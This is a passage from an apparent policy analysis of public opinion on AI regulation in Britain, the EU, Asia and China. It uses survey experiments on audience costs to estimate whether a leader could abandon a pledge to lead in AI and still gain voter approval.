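Support for caution is lower in questions where it would mean giving up more. Nearly everyone would accept a delay to new products, but the public split almost evenly when the choice was between caution and staying at the frontier. About two in five people put keeping up first in both 2024 and 2025, although the wording differed. Of these questions, the one from 2024 comes closest to asking whether Britain should try to build frontier models, but it is more than two years old and didn't include the option of an agreement under which other countries would hold back too.

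Two of the professors behind the King's College London survey disagree about how to interpret it. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, thought people's instinct was to move more carefully. The 66 percent had agreed only to tolerate slower development as a side effect of regulation, which supports Simperl's view. Her view fits less well with *UK Compass*, in which 65 percent thought AI was already moving too fast.

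In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73 percent favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, though this wording leaves it unclear whether they objected to the development or only to its speed. Support was 87 percent for a safety regime, 71 percent for licensing and 60 percent for banning AI that could become smarter than humans. As in American polls, safeguards were more popular than a ban, but a majority of British respondents still backed the ban when asked about it on its own.

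The wording of a ban matters here too. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports that banning new AI research was the only policy in Public First's 2024 poll that more people thought bad than good. A ban on all new research would stop work on medical tools and other systems that people want. A limit on smarter-than-human AI would let most of that work continue, so a government could present it as a narrow safety measure.

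It is less clear whether any of this would win votes. Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), found in June that people most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues facing the country. In a July poll for ICS.AI, which sells AI to public bodies, 13 percent named AI as their biggest current concern, while 71 percent named the cost of living. Compare the Cloud's *Half of Britons say government is not moving fast enough on AI* (2026) reports that about half the respondents also thought the government was too slow on AI, a complaint that could come from people who want more AI or people who want more rules.

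*UK Compass* goes further, claiming that worry about AI is already changing how people vote. Former Labour voters in its survey were markedly more worried about AI than those who had stayed with Labour, and many had moved to the Greens or to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. But people who have lost faith in a government may be gloomier about many things, and the survey can't show that worry about AI made them leave. The report suggests that worried voters who distrust the state go to Reform, while those who still trust it go to the Greens. Its regional figures fit this poorly. Reform gained 21 points in Scotland, where 51 percent had no trust at all in the government's ability to control AI, but only 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64 percent had none.

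As in the United States, distrust could reduce the reward for leaders who hold back. Four in five people in the survey doubted that the UK government could control AI.

### The European Union

The European Commission surveyed people in all EU member states for a Special Eurobarometer in February and March 2026. Eighty percent agreed that AI should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety" even if developers face constraints. Only 15 percent wanted as few restrictions as possible even if that meant some safety risks (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 2026).

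Europeans also want their own technology. In the same survey, 74 percent supported helping EU companies develop European-owned AI tools, and 82 percent wanted the EU to depend less on outside technology. Womandigital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that 80 percent thought it important to make the EU a global leader in technological infrastructure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 60 percent of Europeans wanted both careful regulation of AI and European leadership in infrastructure. Like the American pledge, that goal is broad enough to allow limits on the most powerful AI.

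Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they would switch to a European digital provider even at a slightly higher price. A separate YouGov survey in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland found that just over 60 percent liked the idea of replacing American services such as data storage and email with European ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Almost Two Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*.

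This wish for independence could make restraint more or less popular, depending on which companies it restrained. American companies develop many of the models that Europeans use, so rules on frontier AI would mostly affect foreign firms. Many voters would probably welcome that. *UK Compass* found that British opinion of AI companies was unfavourable by 24 points overall, and by 33 points when the question specified American ones. An agreement that stopped European companies from catching up while leaving American models in use would be less popular, because 82 percent want to reduce their dependence and the agreement could make it permanent.

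European support for regulation doesn't seem to come mainly from hostility to AI. Euronews (2025) reports that a November 2025 survey in seven EU countries found people fairly positive about AI but wanting tighter rules. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes another multi-country survey as evidence of a "constructive mandate" for governments to shape the technology. Neither result suggests that a leader would gain much by opposing AI itself.

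Whether voters reward restraint might also depend on which institution imposes it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, with fieldwork outside the United States from January to April 2025. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians did. A German chancellor could plausibly win approval by supporting EU rules, while an Italian prime minister might do better with national ones.

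### More hopeful publics in Asia and the Gulf

People in several countries outside Europe and North America view AI more favorably. Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their government to regulate AI. Worldwide, the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, according to Stanford data in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

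For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. About three in five people in emerging economies, which included both Gulf states, were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Across all 47 countries, 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. People can be hopeful about AI and still want rules, but these questions don't show how they would react to a government that gave up growth or national prestige to slow it down.

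### Distance from the frontier and hopes of growth

Distance from the frontier alone doesn't seem to make restraint much more popular, even though countries further behind would give up less by holding back. Britain is a reasonable test. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the country can't and shouldn't try to out-build the United States or China. The share of Britons who think AI is moving too fast is almost the same as the American share. The closely divided Public First question also suggests that many people value a place at the frontier even in a country with little prospect of leading.

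It may matter more to how voters judge a broken pledge. A British leader who abandoned the ambition to be an AI superpower could say, fairly convincingly, that the goal had been unrealistic. An American president would find that excuse harder to use, although foreigners might believe it. In June 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and clear majorities in 11 of them thought China had overtaken the United States in AI, according to The Next Web.

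Expectations of economic growth look like a better guide to opinion. Britons are pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy, with 39 percent seeing it as a risk and 20 percent as an opportunity in a 2025 Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults, reported in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*. A leader who slows AI would risk less support among voters who don't expect to benefit from it than among voters who would feel they were giving up better jobs and faster growth.

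People who are hopeful about AI can still want strict rules. In *UK Compass*, 30 percent of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI and 79 percent wanted strong regulation, compared with 17 percent and 86 percent of White British respondents. The two groups differ in other ways, including age and trust in government, so this comparison is only suggestive. Optimism probably affects support for a pause more than support for regulation, because people can reasonably expect a well-regulated technology to keep producing economic benefits.

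Fear of AI doesn't always lead to support for restraint either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. The researchers expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of these uses, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. Voters might react the same way to frontier AI if they thought a hostile country would build it anyway.

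### What surveys in China can show

In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its citizens appear enthusiastic about the technology. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, found that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. If those answers reflect real opinion, the policy gap that would produce a reverse audience cost is probably small in China, and might even favour pressing ahead.

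Surveys in China are difficult to interpret because people may hide unwelcome opinions. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. More than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at only 50 to 70 percent. A question about trusting AI is less dangerous to answer than one about trusting the party, so the distortion may be smaller. It would be larger if a pollster asked whether the government should abandon one of its official goals.

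Chinese respondents approve of some uses of AI less than others. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country, including China. Surveys can therefore show which uses of AI people like least, even when they are a poor guide to total support. This is some reason to take seriously the survey experiments described below, which compare groups of Chinese respondents who read different versions of the same events.

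### Whether insiders can punish an authoritarian leader

In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged Fearon's view that democracies have an advantage in crises. Most authoritarian leaders need the support of insiders, such as senior party officials or army officers, who can sometimes remove a leader who fails. Weeks argued that such a leader can generate audience costs that foreigners will notice if insiders are able and willing to act together against the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments can see that punishment is possible.

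Acting together against a leader is dangerous, since anyone who moves too early may be imprisoned. It is easier where a ruling party or an officer corps has its own organisation and its members expect to keep their positions under a successor, and much harder where the leader personally controls appointments and the secret police. Weeks therefore expected a single-party state to be more like a democracy than like a personal dictatorship. Soviet party insiders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and their complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

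Weeks tested the argument on military disputes by checking whether the target of a challenge responded with military action, since a target that believes a threat should be less likely to resist. Democracies had no significant advantage over most types of autocracy, though personal dictatorships did worse. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, object that many disputes in the standard data contain no explicit threat, and that a target's military response doesn't show whether the threat eventually worked. Their criticism weakens the statistical evidence on both sides but has little effect on Weeks's account of how insiders punish a leader.

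China's position in this scheme has changed as Xi Jinping has concentrated authority. Its powerful ruling party should help insiders coordinate, but the legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi has since purged senior military officers. Both changes make it harder for anyone to punish him for abandoning a goal. Under Weeks's condition, insiders must also disapprove of the decision. Officials responsible for industrial policy or the armed forces might resent limits on AI, while others might welcome them if they feared that powerful AI could escape the party's control. In Gulf monarchies, the insiders who could punish a leader are often members of the ruling family. Saudi princes, for example, deposed King Saud in 1964.

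### How Chinese citizens react to backing down

Ordinary Chinese citizens can't vote a leader out, but they can protest, and nationalist protests sometimes turn against the government. Officials allowed anti-American demonstrations after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They prevented similar protests in 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and the government wanted to settle the dispute. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that tolerating protests can show foreign governments that a concession would be politically risky at home.

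*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China. One described an imaginary crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, as audience cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a step towards future success.

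China's pledge to lead the world in AI seems closer to vague tough talk than to an explicit threat, even with its 2030 target date. China could accept limits on frontier models while pointing to its strength in robots or cheaper AI. These experiments suggest that Chinese leaders could miss such a goal and lose little public approval, especially if they described the delay as temporary.

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a survey experiment to test how the Chinese government could justify backing down from a confrontation with Japan over the disputed Diaoyu/Senkaku islands. Some justifications reduced public opposition, including mediation by the United Nations and an appeal to China's image of itself as a peaceful country. A leader could use both to defend an international agreement on AI. AI isn't tied to a history of invasion and humiliation as territory is, so a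 retreat over AI would probably be easier to justify. But an agreement that looked like American pressure to keep China behind could revive much of the same resentment.

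## Experiments on leaders who go back on their word

The experiments on Chinese respondents follow a method from Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, which provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Political scientists have since repeated and altered the experiment many times. Their results give a rough estimate of how much public support leaders lose by breaking a commitment, but almost all of them concern war, and the loss from breaking a pledge about AI could be quite different.

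### How the experiments work

Tomz avoided the selection effect in the historical record by asking Americans about a hypothetical president. Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to intervene but sent no troops when the invasion continued. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

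Participants were randomly assigned to read one of the two versions, so the two groups were alike on average. The threats studied also weren't skewed by cautious leaders avoiding the riskiest ones. The United States stayed out of the fighting in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the leader making a threat and then abandoning it.

In Tomz's experiment, approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who had made the empty threat. Levy and colleagues, who later built on the experiment, report that 72 percent of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's "saying one thing and doing another". The share falls to 61 percent when those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and strength, and the American interests at stake, and found audience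 costs under a wide range of conditions. These costs were larger once fighting had begun. But Trager and Vavreck point out that a president who added a display of force to a spoken threat lost no more approval by retreating than one who had only spoken.

### Breaking a threat and breaking a promise

The president in Tomz's experiment never went to war, so the experiment couldn't show whether a leader who had made a threat would have done better to carry it out. Levy and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept Tomz's invasion story but had the president either keep or break each kind of commitment. In some versions, a president who changed course cited new information.

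| What the president said | What the president did | Respondents | Approval (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 369 | 51 | 46 to 57 |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 372 | 41 | 36 to 46 |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 370 | 51 | 46 to 56 |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 365 | 53 | 47 to 58 |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 372 | 29 | 24 to 33 |
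| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 378 | 65 | 61 to 70 |

The president lost 22 points for dropping a threat without explanation, compared with staying out as promised, and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, compared with carrying out a threat. The sample was young (86 percent were under 44, against 44 percent of American adults) and included too many men and graduates. Separate analyses of these groups gave similar results, which makes it somewhat less likely that the skewed sample explains the findings.

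The follow-up questions help explain why the two penalties differ. Abandoning a threat raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points, while breaking a promise to stay out raised it by only 8. But the share who doubted that other countries would believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points in both cases. Apparently, people can think their country has become less credible without holding it strongly against the president.

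The smaller penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again penalized a president who abandoned a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. Either people care less about consistency itself than Levy and colleagues concluded, or they care about it only at certain times and in certain circumstances.

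A president who pledged to lead in AI and then held back looks more like the leader who made a threat and did nothing. But a president who promised to leave AI companies alone and then imposed limits on them would look more like the leader who stepped in after promising to stay out. The experiments found a penalty of either 12 points or none for that. The US government has committed both to leading in AI and, in its September accord with the industry, to leaving companies largely to police themselves. The opposition would presumably remind voters of whichever commitment made the president look worse.

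### What a committed leader gains or loses

A president who has already threatened force can no longer earn the 51 percent that comes from staying out as promised. The remaining choice is between carrying out the threat, at 53 percent, and dropping it, at 29. Dropping it therefore costs 24 points, which split into two parts:

change in approval = policy gap + inconsistency effect

−24 = (51 − 53) + (29 − 51)

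The policy gap compares the two presidents who kept their word, one by staying out and the other by fighting. The inconsistency effect compares two presidents who stayed out, only one of whom had threatened to fight. The same calculation applies to a president who breaks a promise to stay out, with the two policies reversed.

| Change of course | Policy gap | Inconsistency effect | Change in approval |
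|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a threat, no reason | −2 | −22 | −24 |
| Drops a threat, citing new information | −2 | +14 | +12 |
| Breaks a promise to stay out, no reason | +2 | −12 | −10 |
| Breaks a promise to stay out, citing new information | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Respondents liked war and peace about equally in this scenario, so nearly all of the 24-point loss came from the broken threat. Americans are much less evenly divided on AI. If the inconsistency effect were the same size, a president who abandoned a leadership pledge without giving a reason would neither gain nor lose support overall if restraint were about 22 points more popular than pressing ahead. Given the margin of error, that figure could be anywhere from 16 to 30.

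In a poll with two options and no undecided respondents, a 22-point lead is a split of 61 to 39. The December 2025 Fox News question split about 80 to 20 for careful development, well above that threshold. The British question on responsible development or staying at the frontier split 43 to 39, well below it. Both comparisons assume that people approve of a leader who picks the option they prefer and disapprove of one who doesn't. In practice, many would judge the leader by party, but party loyalty would probably soften the penalty for inconsistency too. If it reduced the penalty and the reward in the same proportion, the same lead would still be enough to offset the penalty, but both effects on approval would be smaller.

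The break-even point is probably somewhat lower than 22. Levy and colleagues had no group in which the president said nothing, so their 22 points include any belligerence cost, the approval lost by making the threat itself. A leader who has already made a commitment would already have lost that approval. If the threat alone lowered approval by 7 points, a policy gap of 15 points, measured in a poll that mentions no pledge, would be enough to break even.

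### Giving a reason

Backing down with a good explanation can be more popular than following through. The president who dropped a threat after receiving new information had 65 percent approval, 12 points more than the one who carried it out. If this applied to AI, the president could break even by choosing restraint even if it were 14 points less popular than pressing ahead.

The explanation in the experiment was unusually strong. Respondents read that new information suggested the conflict was not in America's interests and that military experts agreed the country should stay out, and nobody in the story disputed either point. When Levy and colleagues tested the two points separately in a later survey, each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, the new information slightly more than the experts' agreement. A president who paused frontier AI after a serious accident could fairly easily point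 to new information. Expert agreement would be harder to find, because AI researchers and executives publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

An earlier experiment by the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, from which Levy and colleagues took their wording, also found a smaller bonus. Approval was 39 percent for the president who backed down on new information and 33 percent for the one who had stayed out from the start, a difference small enough to be chance. It seems safer to conclude that a convincing reason can remove the penalty than that it will raise a leader's approval.

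The reason a leader gives for backing down may not even have to be new. During the transition after the 2016 election, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, gave respondents a story in which Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President" abandoned a threat. Trump and Obama both reduced disapproval by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Democrats accepted this justification from Trump although they doubted his credibility.

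Evers and colleagues also found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. This is evidence against the idea that loyal supporters would forgive a president anything. But the survey came before Trump took office, and views of him may have hardened in the ten years since. A president's supporters might also be more or less forgiving on an issue that divides their party.

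### What people object to in an empty threat

The standard experiment measures the belligerence cost and the inconsistency penalty together. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate them and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the two also varied considerably with the leader's constituency.

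In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), the same two researchers used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what sort of reputation people want their country to have. Hawks, who favour a forceful foreign policy, worried that inconsistency would damage the country's reputation. Doves were just as worried about a reputation for belligerence and interfering abroad. A dove can therefore care about the country's reputation and still be relieved when a president abandons a threat.

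People who fear an AI race could react in the same way. They might think that promising "global dominance" did the damage and that restraint would help repair it. The average penalty would then be a poor guide for any particular leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of voters would take 10 points off a leader who broke the pledge and the other 40 percent would take off 40. The average penalty is 22 points, as in the military experiment. But a leader who depends on the first group could gain from restraint with a policy gap of just over 10 points, while one who depends on the second would need a gap of more than 40.

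A Republican president is probably closer to the second case, since Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. But the comparison is loose, because a foreign policy hawk may also distrust technology companies, and these experiments don't show that hawks would want AI companies to operate without restrictions.

William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis go further in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), questioning whether the earlier experiments measured concern about reputation at all. As Nomikos explains in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), they gave some Americans the usual story about a US president and others the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. If people punish empty threats to protect America's reputation, they should have no reason to punish a foreign leader's. Respondents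 did so anyway, which suggests that Americans dislike inconsistent politicians of any nationality. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out, which left less approval to lose.

Nomikos and Sambanis argue that people penalize leaders more for incompetence, meaning failure to achieve the outcome people wanted or expected, than for inconsistency. In the standard story, respondents have to guess why a president backed down and whether intervention would have worked. If they assume the president blundered, they will disapprove for that reason, and the experimenter will record their disapproval as an audience cost. To control for these guesses, the researchers told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When people expected success, they thought less of a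 president who stayed out from the start, so the additional loss of approval from backing down was smaller. Nomikos reports that incompetence lowered approval by 28 percent, far more than inconsistency did.

Nomikos goes further than the experiments support in concluding that voters won't punish a president for retreating from a war they never wanted. Even under the incompetence explanation, voters still dislike inconsistency in general, and a leader can disappoint people's expectations even with a policy they like. The conclusion would be good news for a leader who wanted to slow AI, since most Americans say it is moving too fast. But many of them also want their country to win the AI race, so a pause might give them the slowdown they want but look like a failure to win.

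### The leader's reputation and the rival's response

Voters' reactions also depend on who is changing course. Survey experiments have repeatedly found that Americans respond better when a hawk makes peace with a rival than when a dove does. Because compromise is out of character for a hawk, it reassures people that the policy is sound and that the leader isn't naive. By the same logic, a president who had spent years promoting an AI race might find it easier to sell a slowdown than one who had always worried about the technology. The leadership pledge would then hurt the president by making the reversal inconsistent, but help by making it more believable.

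Trager and Vavreck found a similar pattern for parties in experiments on representative samples of Americans. Republican presidents had higher approval than Democratic ones after peaceful outcomes, specifically among independents. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones after losing a war. Endorsements from the other party helped presidents most when they were out of character. Support from Republicans in Congress helped a Democratic president who chose peace, while support from congressional Democrats helped a Republican president only after a decision to fight. If voters reacted the same way on AI, a Republican president would gain less than a Democrat from the other party's support for restraint, though a Republican might also need it less.

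A hawkish reputation that helps a leader at home can make people abroad less willing to return a concession. In April and May 2021, more than 4,500 Americans read a fictional story in which the Russian president closed military bases in the Arctic and offered to find common ground. When the United States was the stronger power in the region and Russia closed one of seven bases, about 30 percent wanted America to reduce its own bases if the Russian president had a reputation as a hawk, compared with 16 points more if he had a reputation as a dove. People were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace.

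Chinese officials might well be equally suspicious of an American president who promised to dominate AI and then proposed a mutual slowdown. If China refused to join a pause, the president would find it harder to defend at home, so foreign distrust could reduce the domestic advantage.

The Arctic experiment also included a version in which Russia was the stronger power. Only 17 percent of people wanted to respond when a hawkish Russian leader closed a single base, and the share was less than 3 points higher when the leader was a dove. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, which left the United States ahead, average support for responding rose from 18 to 44 percent. Three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is. A small Chinese concession might therefore do little to help an American president who wanted to slow down, but a large, visible one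 could help a good deal.

China may have its own reasons to make it easier for a leader to back down from a commitment. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) examines whether a state can release an opponent from a public commitment by de-escalating. If a rival concedes something, the committed leader can retreat without appearing to surrender. Trager and Vavreck found that a foreign concession brought presidents higher approval than any other outcome, including a successful war. If China visibly gave something up in an AI agreement, voters could see the agreement more as a concession their leader had won than as a broken pledge.

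### Why voters might want to punish a bluff

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz used poker to ask why sensible voters would punish a leader caught bluffing, since bluffing can be good strategy. Ashworth and Ramsay (2024) answer with a mathematical model in which voters care only about results, not consistency. They work out how voters should reward and punish leaders to get the best results for themselves.

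In the model, two countries share something valuable, such as territory. The leader of the home country learns privately how likely their country is to win a war, then either leaves things as they are or starts a crisis by demanding more. The foreign country can fight or offer a new division. If it makes an offer, the home leader can accept, which counts as backing down, or go to war. War harms both countries, but the leader may bear only part of the harm to the home country. In the basic version, voters see whether there was a crisis and whether it ended in war or a settlement, but not the terms. They set in advance the probability that they will keep the leader in each case.

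Voters always do best by giving a leader who starts a crisis and then settles a lower chance of re-election than a leader who never starts one. Without this penalty, leaders with little chance of winning a war would start crises just to collect an offer, and the foreign country, knowing this, would offer less to everyone. The penalty deters the weaker leaders, so the foreign country takes a challenge more seriously and makes a better offer. Voters accept punishing some leaders who got them a reasonable deal because the rule improves the deals available.

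Whether voters should prefer backing down to fighting depends on the cost of war. The table applies Ashworth and Ramsay's formulas to two invented cases. In both, the home country starts with half of the prize and its leader feels half of its war costs. In the first case, war costs each country a tenth of the prize. In the second, it costs the home country four tenths and its rival two tenths. The figures are percentage chances of re-election. The 90 is arbitrary, and only the differences within a row matter.

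| Cost of war | Leader never starts a crisis | Leader starts one and settles | Leader starts one and fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| High | 90 | 55 | 60 |

The leader who settles always does worse than the one who never started a crisis, which is the comparison Fearon defended in 2013 and Tomz tested. But once a crisis has begun, the leader in the low-cost case is more likely to be re-elected after settling than after fighting (a reverse audience cost). Ashworth and Ramsay's general result therefore supports punishing empty threats, but it doesn't show that a leader who has already made one should carry it out.

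The model's implications for AI are more troubling when war would be very destructive. Voters in the model then do best by punishing a settlement more than a war. This makes their leader so unwilling to settle that the rival concedes everything, and the war never happens. If an unrestrained AI race is the equivalent of war, the model seems to imply that voters should hold leaders to the race most firmly when racing is most dangerous. That works only because both countries in the model know how destructive war would be and the rival always gives way in time. Neither condition seems likely to hold for AI, where governments and companies disagree about how great the danger is.

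A pledge to lead in AI also probably doesn't resemble the demand that starts the crisis. Ashworth and Ramsay's penalty helps voters because it discourages leaders from provoking a rival in the hope of a concession. A president who promises to win the AI race mainly to please investors or voters isn't asking China for anything, so voters have no strategic reason to punish the president for dropping the promise, though they may still dislike the inconsistency.

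Ashworth and Ramsay also consider voters who can see the terms of a settlement and punish a leader who accepts less than a minimum they set. A published AI agreement would let voters do something similar, and a president who obtained matching limits on Chinese companies might escape the penalty that a one-sided pause would bring. But Ashworth and Ramsay recognise that ordinary citizens would struggle to evaluate a detailed nuclear agreement. An agreement about the computing power used to train AI models would hardly be easier to evaluate.

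### From military threats to AI pledges

How much of the 22-point penalty would apply to AI depends on its cause. Americans dislike politicians who say one thing and do another, even when they are foreign leaders, so that dislike should apply to AI too. Voters may also worry that enemies will stop believing American threats, but this concern applies less to AI, because slowing AI companies doesn't show that a country would fail to defend an ally.

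The experiments also make the broken commitment obvious, because respondents read about the threat and the retreat within a few minutes and then give their opinion. Voters may have heard a pledge about AI years before a leader broke it, if they heard it at all. News coverage and opposition attacks could remind them, but some would never notice the reversal, so the penalty in a real election would probably be smaller.

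People's views about war may also be a poor guide to their views about economic policy. When Americans read about a president who threatened tariffs over a trade deficit, they disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. Tariffs resemble AI policy more than an invasion does, because they affect prices and jobs at home and a president can abandon them without deserting a country under attack. But a tariff threat is aimed at a particular country, and people can easily see what they would lose if the president carried it out. The benefits and harms of continuing to race in AI are more uncertain, and voters disagree about them.

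Adding the policy gap to the inconsistency effect also assumes that neither influences the other. Levy and colleagues measured the penalty among people who were about equally happy with war and peace. People who strongly favour restraint might hardly notice that it breaks a promise, which would lower the break-even point. People who strongly oppose it might treat the broken promise as another reason to object. The average penalty on AI could be above or below 22 points, depending on how many people are in each group.

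Finally, Levy and colleagues' story ends before anyone learns how the decision turned out. If Nomikos and Sambanis are right about competence, later events would matter more to a leader than the first reaction to the broken pledge. This could help a president who slowed AI shortly before another country had a serious accident with it. It could also hurt a president whose pause prevented a disaster, because voters would not see the disaster but would hear about a Chinese breakthrough during the pause.

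## Experiments on what people want from AI policy

Whether a president could break a leadership pledge and still gain depends on how much more people approve of restraint than of pressing ahead. Experiments on military threats can't measure that difference, and poll results vary widely, partly because each question combines several ideas. A few researchers have tried to separate those ideas by varying them at random. Others have tested whether hearing about China, or about AI's possible effects on jobs or the environment, changes what people want.

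### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The purpose, rule-maker and scope all varied at random.

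Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. The preference for safety was nearly the same for work, policing and war, but varied much more between countries. The table shows the preferences in percentage points, with a minus sign where people preferred the opposite.

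| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

The Chinese preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 percent of the time. The Indian preference also fell just short of significance. Both become significant without the weights that the researchers used to make the samples more representative, so people in both countries may slightly prefer safety.

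Yet Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States. People can evidently want AI regulated without wanting the rules to put safety first. The large majorities who ask for "more regulation" in polls may therefore include some people who want rules that help the industry grow.

Chinese respondents also preferred national rules made by the government. This is close to official policy, so their answers could reflect caution about disagreeing with the government as well as conviction. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to expect the Chinese public to press its leaders for an international agreement.

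Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which suggests that an American president would gain little just from making the rules international. The proposals didn't mention China or whether other countries would obey the rules, so this result doesn't show whether Americans would prefer a joint slowdown to a unilateral one.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But politicians and their advisers tend to come from the same class, and might underestimate how much other voters care about safety.

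Left-right ideology made no difference to people's preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and welfare, so this doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans agree. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, put more weight on safety. The researchers therefore expect opinion to change as people experience the technology, much as views on nuclear power have responded to major events.

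Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, and none would have stopped companies from training more powerful models. It therefore didn't directly test support for restraint. Someone who chose safety rules for the workplace may have been thinking about managers using AI to monitor staff, and a law against that would hardly affect frontier development.

### How large is the policy gap?

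The 12-point preference for safety cannot be compared directly with the result of the December 2025 Fox News poll, in which careful development led rapid development by about 60 points. The Fox News figure is the share of people who chose one answer minus the share who chose the other. The conjoint figure is how much a feature changes a proposal's chance of beating a randomly generated alternative.

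In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so a preference for safety couldn't affect the choice. The whole effect, 12.5 points before rounding, must have come from the other 57 percent:

lead for safety when the purposes differ = 12.5 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 22 points

That is a split of about 61 to 39. For Americans alone, the effect was 16.8 points, which gives a lead of about 29 points, or a split of 65 to 35. In China, the same calculation gives about 51 to 49. Measured on the same scale, Americans' preference for safety in the experiment was roughly half as large as their preference for careful development in the Fox News poll.

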